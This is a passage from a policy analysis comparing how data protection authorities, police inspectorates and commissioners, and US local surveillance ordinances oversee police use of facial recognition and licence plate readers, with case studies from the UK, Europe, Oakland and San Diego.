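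The force's security staff had received two incident reports about it at the time, one concerning an officer who had added the full names of suspects recognised in a shop's camera footage. The ICO found that the Met had processed personal information unlawfully, had not followed its approval processes and had not carried out an impact assessment. Its fourth finding, which matters most for the future, was that the Met was still failing to make sure that staff used only approved outside technology.

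This notice is a use of binding power, and it addresses a common way police acquire AI, which is for someone to open an account. But it came two years after the unapproved use it punished. It also concerned the approval process, so a force that completes the paperwork properly can use the same kind of tool.

In November 2018, the ICO served an enforcement notice on the Met over its Gangs Matrix, a database that graded people by their supposed risk of gang violence and did not clearly separate victims from offenders. The notice gave the force six months to fix the database. The ICO therefore does not need a new law about algorithms to act against tools that rank people by risk.

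In 2024 the ICO fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for a breach that did not involve AI, the accidental publication of details of its entire workforce. The ICO said the fine would have been £5.6 million without its policy of reducing fines for public bodies. That policy rests on the reasonable view that a large fine takes money from public services, but it also makes fines a weak deterrent for a chief constable who wants to try a new system.

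### Authorities that used stronger powers

Other European authorities have been willing to tell police that a tool was unlawful.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued the clearest refusal. The interior ministry had bought a live facial recognition system called SARI Real Time, with a watchlist of up to 10,000 people, and sent the Garante its impact assessment before switching the system on. In March 2021 the Garante replied that no Italian law authorised the system. It would process the faces of everyone present, including people at political demonstrations who were of no interest to the police, and the Garante held that only a specific law could permit a move from watching suspects to watching everybody.

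After the refusal, the ministry did not put the system into use, although it had paid for it and wanted it. In December 2021 the Italian parliament suspended facial recognition cameras in public places, at first until the end of 2023 and later until the end of 2025. Police could still use them if the Garante gave a favourable opinion, so for a time the law turned a duty to consult into something close to prior approval.

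In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) after some employees used Clearview AI to identify people without authorisation. The fine was for unlawfully processing biometric data and failing to carry out an impact assessment. The authority also ordered the police to train staff, to inform the people affected if secrecy rules allowed it, and to get Clearview to erase the data as far as possible.

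The fine was less than 0.01 per cent of the Swedish police's annual spending. The searches had already stopped in early 2020, after the press reported on the company's police customers, so the reporting is more likely than the regulator to have ended them. The order to train staff may have prevented a repeat.

In France, too, the regulator acted after a press report. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that police had been using video analysis software from the Israeli company BriefCam since 2015, and that the software included a facial recognition function. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, investigated and found one police investigation in which officers had used that function. In December 2024 it gave the interior ministry formal notice to bring its use of such software into compliance within two months, and to remove or lock the facial recognition function.

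The ministry could keep using the rest of the software, which searches recorded video for a type of vehicle or a colour of clothing, in criminal investigations if it followed the existing rules. The CNIL changed practice, but it did so nine years after police had started using the software, and the change affected a function that, as far as the CNIL found, they had hardly used.

In Hamburg, the police resisted oversight of their facial recognition software. After riots at the G20 summit in July 2017, they collected photographs and video from their own cameras, public transport, the media and members of the public, and used software to make a template of every face in them. Investigators could use the database to follow a suspect from one scene to the next, but it also held templates of many people who had only been passing by.

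In December 2018 Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, ordered the police to delete the templates. He argued, much as the Garante would later, that no law allowed police to create them for people under no suspicion. The city government challenged the order in court, and in October 2019 the Hamburg administrative court annulled it. The court held that a general clause permitting strictly necessary processing could be a sufficient legal basis, and that Caspar had not shown a breach in how the police actually used the data. The police deleted the database in May 2020 because they no longer needed it for the G20 prosecutions.

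The templates have been deleted, but not because of Caspar's order. Hamburg and Italy differ on whether a general law that lets police do what is strictly necessary also lets them process the faces of thousands of people under no suspicion. If it does, the authority has to show case by case that a particular use was unnecessary, which is hard when the police hold all the evidence about what they need. Otherwise, the authority can refuse the tool outright and leave parliament to decide.

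### The order to Europol

The European Data Protection Supervisor issued the most ambitious order, which concerned Europol. National police send Europol large datasets to analyse, such as the contents of seized phones and servers. Under its 2016 founding regulation, Europol could hold personal data only on certain categories of people, including suspects, convicted offenders, their contacts, victims and witnesses. A seized server contains data on many people who fit none of these categories, and nobody knows who they are until someone has sorted the data. Europol was keeping unsorted datasets for years.

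Europol itself raised the problem with the supervisor in 2019, and an inquiry began that April. In September 2020 the supervisor admonished the agency for storing data on people with no established link to crime, and told it to propose a remedy. Europol produced an action plan and began to label and review its data, but set no time limit for this work.

In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor gave Europol six months to sort each new set of data and delete whatever it had not linked to one of the permitted categories. Europol got twelve months to do the same for the data it already held, which the Guardian reported came to at least four petabytes, or four million gigabytes.

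The European Commission had already proposed a new regulation for Europol in December 2020, three months after the admonishment. The EU's legislators adopted it in June 2022, when the agency still had about half of its twelve months left. The regulation gave Europol 18 months to sort new data, extendable to three years. Articles 74a and 74b let the agency keep processing data it already held, under certain conditions, which removed most of the deletion order's force. The regulation also allowed Europol to use personal data in research projects, including to develop algorithms.

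The supervisor went to court in September 2022 to have the two articles annulled, arguing that the legislators had retroactively legalised what it had ordered Europol to stop. A year later the EU's General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible. It held that the supervisor could not challenge the articles because they did not directly concern it in the legal sense. The court did not decide whether the articles were lawful.

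The order had some effect. Europol previously had no deadline for sorting its data and now has one, although it can be six times as long as the supervisor wanted. The order also made the dispute over the agency's data public while the new law was being negotiated. Legislators are entitled to disagree with a regulator, but they settled the matter in favour of the agency that had broken the rules, and a police force that expects the same treatment has less reason to obey the next order.

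### Consent, capacity and the question of whether

Critics of this model say that the police have too much control over their own inspection, and the ICO's audits of facial recognition support this criticism. The South Wales and Gwent forces agreed to be audited and agreed what the audit would cover. The Essex and West Yorkshire forces also consented to their audits. The ICO sees auditing as "a constructive process", and cooperation has advantages, since staff talk more freely and a force that has agreed to an audit is more likely to act on the results.

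Auditing by consent did no harm in South Wales, where the agreed scope covered live and retrospective use and whether that use was necessary and proportionate. It did harm in London because the ICO let the Met, the force with the most cameras, choose the time of the audit, though it could have compelled one under section 146. There was a respectable reason to wait, since an audit published during a trial could affect the case. But the delay meant that the review, which made three urgent recommendations, came out after the Met had announced its expansion.

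Staffing is a harder problem to solve. The ICO has roughly a thousand staff to cover every UK organisation that handles personal data, from hospitals to social media companies, and in the EU the AI Act adds to the work of its counterparts. The ICO has recently audited about five forces a year. At that rate it would need more than eight years to audit all 43 forces in England and Wales once, and about three years to audit the 14 that now use live facial recognition. The ICO therefore asks every force to learn from the audited ones, and works through the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates chief officers. This only works if forces are candid. In December 2025 the ICO said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it sooner about bias in the Police National Database's search algorithm.

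Data protection law can address the question the public is arguing about, whether police should scan crowds at all, because strict necessity is a test of whether to use a tool. The Garante applied it that way. The deepest objection, that this law is only about handling data, is therefore wrong about the law, but it is much fairer about the ICO's practice. Keaney explained in *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT* that the audits look at governance and are not a detailed assessment of the technology. A force could adopt every improvement on the South Wales list and still scan as many faces as before.

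A regulator that wanted to apply the test more strictly would face the difficulty Caspar met in Hamburg. The "strictly necessary" standard sets no threshold for how serious an offence must be to justify a scan and no limit on how many images a watchlist may hold, so an authority that refuses a deployment has to defend its own judgement against a chief constable's in front of a tribunal.

The ICO partly concedes this. It told the Home Office that a new law would be worthwhile only if it were more specific about particular technologies than the general principles are. It also explained that such a law could strengthen its own oversight, because the ICO could take Parliament's precise conditions for facial recognition into account when deciding whether a force's use was lawful and fair. For example, if the law limited the size of watchlists, an ICO auditor who found one above the limit would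 not need to argue about necessity.

The government has decided that a separate watchdog will also oversee the new rules. The ICO did not oppose a new body, but it warned that two regulators with power over the same cameras could reach contradictory decisions, and it wanted a legal right to be consulted. It also wanted ministers to write any codes of practice and Parliament to approve them. Without such arrangements, a police force that the ICO tells to stop using the cameras could answer that the new watchdog has no objection.

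## The case for specialist police inspectorates and commissioners

The ICO audits how well police forces manage personal data. Judging whether a detective arrested the wrong man because of a face match means assessing detective work, and supporters of specialist oversight think people who understand policing are better placed to do that.

Three specialist bodies in Great Britain have some oversight of police facial recognition. HMICFRS inspects the National Crime Agency and the police forces in England and Wales. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner oversees police retention of DNA and fingerprints and promotes good practice with public cameras. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner covers policing in Scotland.

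### How a match becomes an arrest

A successful retrospective facial recognition search gives an investigator a possible name, and the investigator must then decide what to do with it. A laboratory can test how well the software ranks faces, but officers at a police station decide whether to arrest someone, and if they recorded their reasons, those will be in the case file.

Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes the arrest of a man named Choudhury. The force concluded that it had not racially profiled him, because officers had made their own assessment of the images first. An experienced investigator would probably find that answer weak. The software picks out the faces most like the suspect's from millions of others, so an officer who sees a resemblance between the two pictures has learned little beyond the software's match. A useful check would rely on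 something other than the face, such as the location of the person's phone or an alibi. An inspector reading the case file can see whether anyone made such a check and, if not, ask the officer why.

Inspectors who read a sample of files are likely to find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If officers skip proper checks in one case in 100, an inspector who reads 300 files at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.99^300). If they skip them in one case in 1,000, the chance falls to 26%. Rare faults can still affect many people. About 216,000 of the 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match, so a failure in one in 1,000 of these would mean about 216 cases a year.

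Supporters also argue that chief constables find it harder to dismiss criticism from a former senior officer. In 2019 the Met attacked the University of Essex researchers who had criticised its early trials. It would have had more trouble saying that Sir Andy Cooke did not understand policing, since he ran Merseyside Police before he became chief inspector of constabulary in 2022.

### What each body may demand and order

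The legal powers of the three bodies differ more than their titles suggest.

| | HMICFRS | Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Scottish Biometrics Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The Crown, on ministers' advice | The Home Secretary | The Crown, on the Scottish Parliament's nomination |
| What it can demand | Information, documents and entry to police premises | Documents on DNA and fingerprints that police keep for national security | Information from the police bodies it covers |
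| How it publishes | Its own reports | An annual report, through the Home Secretary | Reports to the Scottish Parliament |
| What it can order | Nothing | Destruction of some DNA and fingerprints | Compliance with its code of practice |

HMICFRS has the strongest right to information. Under the Police Act 1996, its inspectors can serve a notice demanding documents, and a person who ignores it without good reason may have to answer to the High Court. The inspectors can publish what they find, leaving out only material that could harm national security or endanger someone. The Home Secretary can also commission an inspection of a particular subject.

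In 2012 Parliament gave the UK commissioner binding powers over DNA and fingerprints, but these powers do not cover photographs that police take in custody. Police generally need the commissioner's consent to keep the DNA and fingerprints of somebody they arrested for a serious offence but did not charge. The commissioner can also order police to destroy DNA and fingerprints that they are keeping unnecessarily on national security grounds.

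The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner encourages forces to follow a government code of practice on surveillance cameras, reviews how the code is working and gives advice. Forces must take the code into account, but breaking it is not in itself an offence. The commissioner can still observe deployments and report publicly on them. In his November statement, he said that practice differed between forces at the live deployments he had recently observed.

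In 2022 ministers dropped a plan to transfer the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's oversight of police DNA and fingerprints to the ICO. Fraser Sampson, the commissioner at the time, had opposed the transfer and warned that the job was still only half done. The same year, a House of Lords committee recommended a national oversight body for new police technology. The government rejected the recommendation and said it would rely on bodies such as the commissioner instead, according to Biometric Update's *UK government rejects Lords police inquiry's biometrics tech recommendations*.

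The government then left the surveillance camera role, the only one whose title mentions surveillance cameras, vacant for about 15 months. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the vacancy lasted from August 2024 until William Webster took over both the biometrics and surveillance camera roles in November 2025. Essex Police began regular live facial recognition deployments the month the vacancy began, and the Met began using its fixed cameras in Croydon just before it ended.

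Scotland's commissioner is in a stronger legal position. Parliament nominates the commissioner, who writes a statutory code of practice on biometric data, including face images. If Police Scotland departs from the code, the commissioner can serve a compliance notice. If the force ignores the notice, the commissioner can take the force to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court. A specialist commissioner can therefore issue orders about custody photographs in Scotland, but not in England and Wales.

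### The inspection of November 2026

The Home Office asked HMICFRS to investigate retrospective facial recognition because tests had found bias in the algorithm that searches the Police National Database. The inspectorate was to have support from the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales. Its task was to find out whether the bias had affected people, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

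The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* had already reported that the police service was "confident" its training, processes and operational practices protected the public from the bias. This implied that a trained person would catch the mistake if the software favoured the wrong face. The inspectors could check this by looking at what the trained people had done.

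The inspectors found that human checks on matches were unreliable. In some cases, according to findings quoted by CaraComp, officers placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". Police did not always log their use of the technology, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. The algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. CaraComp is a vendor with a commercial interest in the view that matches need careful checking, but the quoted words are the inspectorate's.

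The missing records may be the most serious of these findings, because they weaken every other form of oversight. A defence lawyer cannot challenge a search that nobody recorded, and an ICO auditor cannot sample it. Missing records can also skew the inspectors' own file reading. If officers who skip the log also tend to skip the checks, the cases that inspectors can find will have been handled better than the ones they can't.

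Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The software searches these images, so it can still return someone as a possible match for a crime years later. In 2012 the High Court held that the Met's policy on keeping photographs of people without a conviction was unlawful. In 2015 the first biometrics commissioner, Alastair MacGregor, publicly warned that police had put millions of custody images into a searchable database without proper oversight. He could order police to destroy fingerprints but had no such power over photographs, and could only raise concerns about them.

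CaraComp calls the findings a warning about process and stresses that a match does not imply an arrest, which is fair. Officers who rely too heavily on a match put innocent people at risk of wrongful arrest, but knowing about that risk is different from knowing how many people have been wrongly arrested this way, which the public would most like to know. A count would be hard to produce where forces had not logged their searches.

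The Home Office says it has independently tested a replacement search algorithm that is accurate and free of bias, which police forces can start using in 2027. Better software should reduce the number of wrong faces on the list. But it will not make officers look for an alibi, and they could become less likely to do so if they come to think the software is always right.

### What forces must do in reply

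HMICFRS's recommendations "are not orders", according to its *Police forces' progress against recommendations* (2025). Chief constables and the elected or appointed local bodies that hold forces to account decide whether to act on them. HMICFRS therefore overstated its powers when it announced its report under a headline saying that forces and the National Crime Agency "must improve oversight" of retrospective searches to maintain public confidence.

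Section 55 of the Police Act does require the local body to publish its comments on an inspection report, and the chief constable's, within 56 days and to explain why the force will not follow any recommendation it rejects. The National Crime Agency has an equivalent duty. Its *NCA response to HMICFRS effectiveness and efficiency report* (2026) gives 15 July as the deadline for replying to a report published on 19 May. Replies to the facial recognition report will therefore be due in mid-January 2027 at the latest.

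HMICFRS then tracks each recommendation. A force can certify that it has finished the work, but the inspectorate marks the recommendation as complete only after checking at the next relevant inspection. Until then, the public has only the force's word that the work is done. This matters more for a recommendation about how detectives treat a match than for one about buying equipment, because a chief constable can wrongly believe that new training has worked.

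### Scotland's review of poor images

The inspectors in England and Wales were looking for matches that went too far, whereas a Scottish review a year and a half earlier had found a system that was failing to identify people. *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025), by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and Scotland's police inspectorate, went to the Scottish Parliament in March 2025. It reports that Police Scotland searched the Police National Database 3,813 times in 2023–24, and a separate database of child abuse images 193 times. The Met searched the national database 31,078 times in the same year, about five times as often as Police Scotland after adjusting for population.

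A sizeable share of Police Scotland's custody photographs could not come up in a search. The force told Computer Weekly that a software fault had caused pictures to be captured below the recommended minimum size, and that further compression had made them worse. A person with a record could therefore appear on camera at a new crime and produce no match.

The review recommended that the force improve its images before joining any new facial matching service, including live facial recognition (Police Professional, *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected*). This is about as close as a British specialist has come to setting a condition in advance, but the condition concerns image quality, so the force could meet it and then go ahead. The commissioner deserves some credit for exposing a technical fault, but the review can't be the reason Scottish police search so much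 less than London's, because they were already doing so in the year it examined.

### Belgium's specialist with binding powers

Under a law of July 2018, Belgium's Supervisory Body for Police Information can order police to limit or stop processing personal data, a power that British inspectors lack. This specialist body is the data protection authority for the police only. The lower house of parliament appoints its members, who can also enter police premises and examine police databases.

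The supervisory body used this power at Brussels Airport in 2019, after the head of the federal police, Marc De Mesmaeker, told the magazine *Knack* that July that officers there were using facial recognition. It visited and found that the airport police had begun a trial in early 2017 and had given up on live matching within months because there were too many false alarms. But they had left part of the system running, and it was still making templates of passengers' faces and keeping them for 48 hours.

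The body found that Belgian law gave police no basis for this and that the force had not carried out an impact assessment. It ordered the police to stop, which it could do without a judge's permission.

The order passes the test of causation, because the system was still making templates until the body stepped in. But the police gave up less than it seems, since they had already abandoned the part of the system they wanted, for their own reasons, and the body shut down what was left. The body also learned of the system two years late, from a magazine. The press also reported the federal police's use of Clearview AI before the body found, in 2022, that they had broken the law by trying out the service.

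Binding powers did not help the Belgian specialist find the fault. The Belgian record therefore supports only the narrower claim that a specialist with such powers can act within weeks of finding a fault, whereas HMICFRS would have to wait for a reply and then for its next inspection.

### Advice without orders

An obvious objection to inspectors is that police can ignore them, and the inspectorate sometimes says so itself. In September 2026, it found that forces had made little progress on investigating crime since its previous inspection, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations*. If forces can make so little progress on their most basic work between inspections, they can also fail to improve their paperwork for facial recognition.

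HMICFRS can put pressure on forces by publicly grading their efficiency, effectiveness and legitimacy. It can also place a failing force under closer monitoring, which chief constables want to avoid, as it did with the Met from June 2022 to January 2025. But a grade covers all of a force's work, and is unlikely to fall because officers failed to log some searches.

Supporters argue on principle that inspectors should not have the power to give orders. Chief constables in Britain decide operational matters free from political direction, and they answer for the results. An inspector who could order a detective to change methods would share the blame if the new methods failed, and would later have to inspect the effects of their own order. Michelle Skeer, who wrote the inspectorate's latest annual assessment, warned that police reform must protect this operational independence.

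Operational independence is a strong argument against binding orders on how to run an investigation, but a much weaker one against orders on record-keeping. Requiring a force to log every facial recognition search would cost little and would not reduce its operational independence. Compliance would also be easy to check, since a search either has a log entry or it doesn't. Poor investigations, by contrast, often come from a shortage of detectives, which an order cannot fix. The lack of binding power therefore matters most for record-keeping faults like those the 2026 inspection found.

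### Closeness to the police

The other complaint is that specialists come to see things as the police do. Many of the inspectors are former chief officers, and what they have asked for offers some evidence for the complaint. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 HMICFRS urged forces to make full use of retrospective facial recognition. HMICFRS's *Opportunities to investigate organised immigration crime are being lost* includes frontline staff's lack of direct access to the technology among its findings.

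The inspectorate's legal duty is a more likely explanation for this than friendship with chief constables. Parliament told it to report on whether forces are efficient and effective. An inspector with that task sees an unused tool that finds suspects as a failure, like an unanswered emergency call. An ICO auditor first asks whether the force should be processing the data at all. Appointing more inspectors from outside policing would help a little, but they would still have to answer the same question. Sir Thomas Winsor, a lawyer and former rail regulator, led the inspectorate from 2012 to 2022 under the same duty.

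The 2026 inspection is good evidence against the stronger form of the complaint. The inspectorate wanted more searches in 2025, but found in 2026 that forces were not doing them properly. Its criticism carries more weight with the police because it clearly wants the technology to work. However, an efficiency inspectorate is unlikely to conclude that police should search less or should not scan crowds, so anyone who wants those questions considered will have to take them to another body.

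Delay is a further weakness. In December 2025 Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that the inspectorate would report "shortly", in line with the government's consultation on new rules. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026 but the report did not come out until November, so respondents could not use the best evidence about how police were handling matches.

### A single watchdog

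The government has adopted something like the Lords committee's idea four years after rejecting it. On 4 November 2026, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promised an independent body that would take over and expand existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The original proposal was to build the body on the commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. The regulator can already serve compliance notices on people who do forensic work, so the new body would inherit some experience of enforcement as well as advice.

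Ministers would draw up a statutory code of practice for the police in consultation with the body, which would write no rules on its own. A separate code would cover shops and other businesses. The framework would also apply to other public bodies, and Parliament could add new technologies to it later. It would not extend to Scotland or Northern Ireland.

The watchdog could seek an injunction against a force in extreme cases, but this power is weaker than it sounds. An ICO enforcement notice binds a force unless it appeals, whereas the watchdog would have to bring a case and persuade a judge to get an injunction. The cameras would presumably keep running in the meantime unless the judge granted a temporary order. A small regulator with a tight budget will think hard before suing the Metropolitan Police. But a force that disobeyed an injunction would be in contempt of court, so no chief constable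 could dismiss the ruling as a disagreement between agencies.

The government's proposed test for using the cameras is also loose. The Home Office says police could use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". In a city the size of London, that is true of almost every busy street on any day. Essex Police's stricter policy requires reasonable grounds to suspect that someone on the list will attend. Unless the code of practice tightens the test, the watchdog will have little to enforce on where the vans may go.

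Webster supports the plan and thinks the commitment to a single body should tidy up a cluttered set of regulators. In *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*, he had asked for a regime that turned principles into practice, and he was pleased that the new body would have compliance powers. But he listed several gaps in the government's answer. He did not know which safeguards would be in the act and which in the code. This matters because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than a law. He also did not know how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, or who would decide whether a particular use of the technology was effective and acceptable. The ICO and the inspectorate have so far said least about that last question.

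The campaign group Liberty wants more than the government has offered. In its consultation response, it asked for a short list of lawful purposes set out in legislation and for independent authorisation, with the strictest requirements for the most intrusive uses. Forces would then need approval in advance, whereas the watchdog announced by the Home Office would act only after a force had broken the rules. Liberty also wanted the new body to be properly funded. The Home Office had already invested £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, but its announcement gave no budget for the watchdog.

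HMICFRS and the ICO would stay outside the new body, which would have the power to go to court while the people who read case files and question detectives worked elsewhere. It could use their evidence if the law gave it access. A finding that a force repeatedly arrested people on a match alone would make a much better case for an injunction than a missing policy document. Webster called clear coordination between regulators essential, and the need for such evidence is probably the most practical reason for it.

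None of the plan is law yet. It depends on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not put before Parliament when Webster published his statement on 17 November 2026.

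## The case for local surveillance ordinances

About two dozen American cities and counties have surveillance ordinances, which usually require elected officials to approve a tool before police buy it. No British overseer has to give such approval. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began a national campaign for these laws in September 2016. Boston's was the 22nd, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, which put the number of people living under them at nearly 18 million. In 2025 the Wisconsin Examiner counted 24.

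### Who should decide

American police can often get surveillance equipment without any elected official voting on it. Federal anti-terrorism grants have paid for hundreds of millions of dollars' worth since 2001, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*. Other sources include military surplus, for which police pay only the shipping, and gifts from police foundations, according to *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a guide by the campaign group Restore the Fourth. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) reports that Detroit's police contracted for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or council approval.

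Supporters think the people who will be watched should decide, through their elected officials, whether police can acquire a surveillance tool. They say the council must be free to refuse, or, as the digital rights group EFF puts it, "Communities can say 'no,' full stop."

*Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020) explains why courts are not enough. People can challenge surveillance in court only after it has happened, and vendors' nondisclosure agreements often keep it out of court altogether. Federal courts took more than ten years to start ruling consistently that police need a warrant for Stingrays, devices that locate phones by imitating a phone mast. A council can also limit a tool to certain kinds of crime, for example by allowing it for murder investigations but not for shoplifting, which judges cannot do.

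The weak point in the democratic argument is that the people police watch most are often a minority of voters. If 80% of Londoners support live facial recognition, as Rowley says, an elected council would probably approve it, including for neighbourhoods where most people object. To prevent this, the ACLU would forbid councils to approve a tool that has a "disparate impact" on any community. A strict reading of that rule would exclude almost anything police use more in some districts than in others, so a council that wants such a tool will read the rule loosely.

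### What the model ordinance requires

The ACLU offers cities a model bill, ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024). It sets out these steps:

1. Police ask the council before they apply for a grant, buy or borrow a tool, use an existing tool for a new purpose, or agree to share its data.
2. They publish an impact report covering how the tool works, its purpose, where they will use it, its cost, the harm it could do to civil rights and how they will prevent that harm.
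3. They publish a use policy that lists permitted and forbidden uses, how long they will keep the data, who else may see it and who will check compliance.
4. After at least 21 days, the council holds a public hearing and votes. It may approve the tool only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the proposal safeguards civil rights.
5. Every year, police report how they used the tool, with whom they shared data, and any complaints and breaches. The council then decides again, and must end the use or change the policy if the tool no longer meets the standard.
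6. Anyone can sue over a breach, and a plaintiff who wins recovers legal costs.

Under such an ordinance, a force that wanted to use live facial recognition would need the council to approve its watchlist rules, and to vote again before the force used the cameras for a purpose the policy did not cover. Essex Police can rewrite its policy without anyone else's approval.

The model also covers tools that police already have. Police must start the approval process within 120 days of the law taking effect. If the council has not approved a tool within 180 days of receiving the paperwork, police must stop using it. Council inaction therefore has the same effect as a refusal, which gives police a reason to file on time. Cities such as San Diego have found this rule hard to follow.

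### Advisory boards, paid staff and New York's missing veto

Most councillors know little about surveillance technology, so cities have given them advisers. Oakland, California, set up a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers in January 2016. It reviews each tool and makes a recommendation, and the council decides. Oakland's ordinance also requires councillors to find that no alternative would achieve the same goal for less money or with less harm to civil liberties.

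San Diego passed a similar law in 2022, the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance, with its own volunteer Privacy Advisory Board. Seattle relies more on paid officials. Its chief privacy officer told The Oaklandside (2021) that she had a staff of 18, three of whom worked full time on the surveillance ordinance, and she still called the work "a slog".

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish how they use each tool and to take public comments for 45 days. The police department's inspector general audits compliance. The comments go to the police commissioner, who is free to ignore them, and the city charter does not give the council the power to refuse the police a tool.

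New York's act has had limited success in securing even disclosure. *New CCOPS on the Beat*, a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) and the law firm Hogan Lovells, concluded that New York's police had systematically tried to evade the act. S.T.O.P. campaigns against police surveillance, so it is not neutral, but the report also found encouraging early compliance in many other cities.

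### How often councils refuse

Fidler studied 14 local measures in 2020 and found seven places actively overseeing police surveillance and four doing nothing. Two other measures were too new to judge, and one was impossible to verify. Nearly 60% of the places were active if the two newest are excluded. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis, all in California, had done the most. The inactive places were mostly smaller and may have had no requests to consider.

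These figures show whether a council used its law, but not whether it ever refused a request. The ACLU's model bill would require each council to publish a yearly count of requests approved, rejected and sent back for changes. No such national count exists, so the best evidence comes from individual cities.

San Diego held the largest single vote. In December 2025, after nearly six hours of debate and public comment, the council approved all 54 police technologies it considered, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). It approved 52 of them unanimously, including robots for armed response teams. The council split only on the camera-equipped "Smart Streetlights" (6–2) and automated licence plate readers (5–3).

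Many of the 54 may have been unobjectionable, so a high approval rate does not prove that oversight is a rubber stamp. Contested tools are a better test. Plate readers photograph every passing car, read the number with image recognition software and store it in a database that police can search. Like live facial recognition, they record everyone to find a few. Between 2021 and 2025, the advisers in Oakland and San Diego opposed the use of plate readers four times.

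| City and year | Advisers' recommendation | Elected officials' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland, 2021 | Suspend use for two years | Committee let use continue and told police to hand over records |
| San Diego, 2023 | Reject the proposals as written | Approved, 6–3 |
| Oakland, 2025 | Reject the new contract, 4–2 | Approved, 7–1, with conditions |
| San Diego, 2025 | Stop until police meet conditions | Approved, 5–3 |

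Elected officials kept the license plate readers every time. That is their right, and a city would be less democratic if volunteers could overrule its council. But a police force that expects to win the final vote has less reason to satisfy the volunteers first, and Oakland's police did not satisfy them.

### The audits Oakland never did

Oakland's police had 35 plate readers on patrol cars. In their 2016 policy, they promised audits and said they would delete data after six months. When Brian Hofer, the commission's chair, asked for the records in 2019, the police told him to file a public records request like any member of the public. He did, but they never gave him all the records.

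In February 2021 the commission recommended a two-year suspension. A council committee instead ordered the police to produce the documents. The police brought reports for 2019 and 2020 to a meeting that August and admitted that nobody had carried out the audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. They also acknowledged keeping data for two years, four times as long as their policy allowed. The reports showed for the first time that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans.

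Hofer sued the city as a private citizen in September 2021, seeking the records, the deletion of old data and enforcement of the ordinance. The dispute over the readers ended in a political deal in October 2022. The City of Oakland's *Council President Pro Tempore Sheng Thao Announces Agreement* (2022) credits the deal to work with both Hofer and the police chief. The council approved it unanimously. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Oakland action on license plate readers tries to balance violent crime worries*, police had to cut the storage period to six months, report on the readers every quarter and upgrade their software with $16,000 from the city.

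Police had already promised to follow the same storage limit and had broken that promise. The reporting rule had more effect. The old license plate readers could not produce the required reports or audits, so the police took them offline until they could comply, according to the City of Oakland's (2023) impact report for a replacement.

The rule on audits got rid of Oakland's old readers, which nobody could audit, and made way for a larger system. In 2024 the city began using cameras from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, and it now has about 290, more than eight times the number of old readers.

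In the autumn of 2025 the police asked for a new Flock contract. The commission voted 4–2 against it, and in November a council committee blocked it, as Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reports. A month later the full council approved it with conditions. According to Particle News, an automated digest, these bar sharing with immigration authorities and require two separate approvals for any new data sharing, quarterly independent audits and a new tender within 18 months. The commission's opposition very likely helped win these terms. Hofer, no longer chair, had already sued again, alleging that the police were not following their own rules.

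### San Diego's plate readers, from proposal to removal

San Diego's ordinance grew out of a scandal over police use of streetlight cameras. In 2016 the city agreed to buy streetlights with sensors to measure traffic and parking. In 2018 police realised that about 3,000 of them had cameras and began using the footage without telling the public. After protests, the mayor ordered the cameras off in September 2020, nearly two years before the ordinance passed.

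Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) lists the stages a police request now goes through. Police write a use policy, present it at community meetings in the affected districts, and use the comments to write an impact report. The Privacy Advisory Board then has 90 days to make recommendations. A council committee votes next, followed by the full council. Police report back every year.

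In 2023 San Diego police asked for 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers. That June the board recommended rejecting the proposals because the police had not provided "critical information required by the TRUST Ordinance", according to OB Rag (2023), a local news site. The council approved the readers anyway. According to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025), the first annual review of the readers did not reach the council until December 2025, although the law calls for one every year.

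The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board did its most useful work for that review. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) pointed out that police claimed the license plate readers had assisted with 11 homicides without saying how many homicides there were that year. Nobody at the city appeared to be reading the security audits that Flock commissioned, and the one Flock supplied did not cover privacy. There was also no practical way to confirm independently who had access to the data, so the board wanted a written guarantee from the company.

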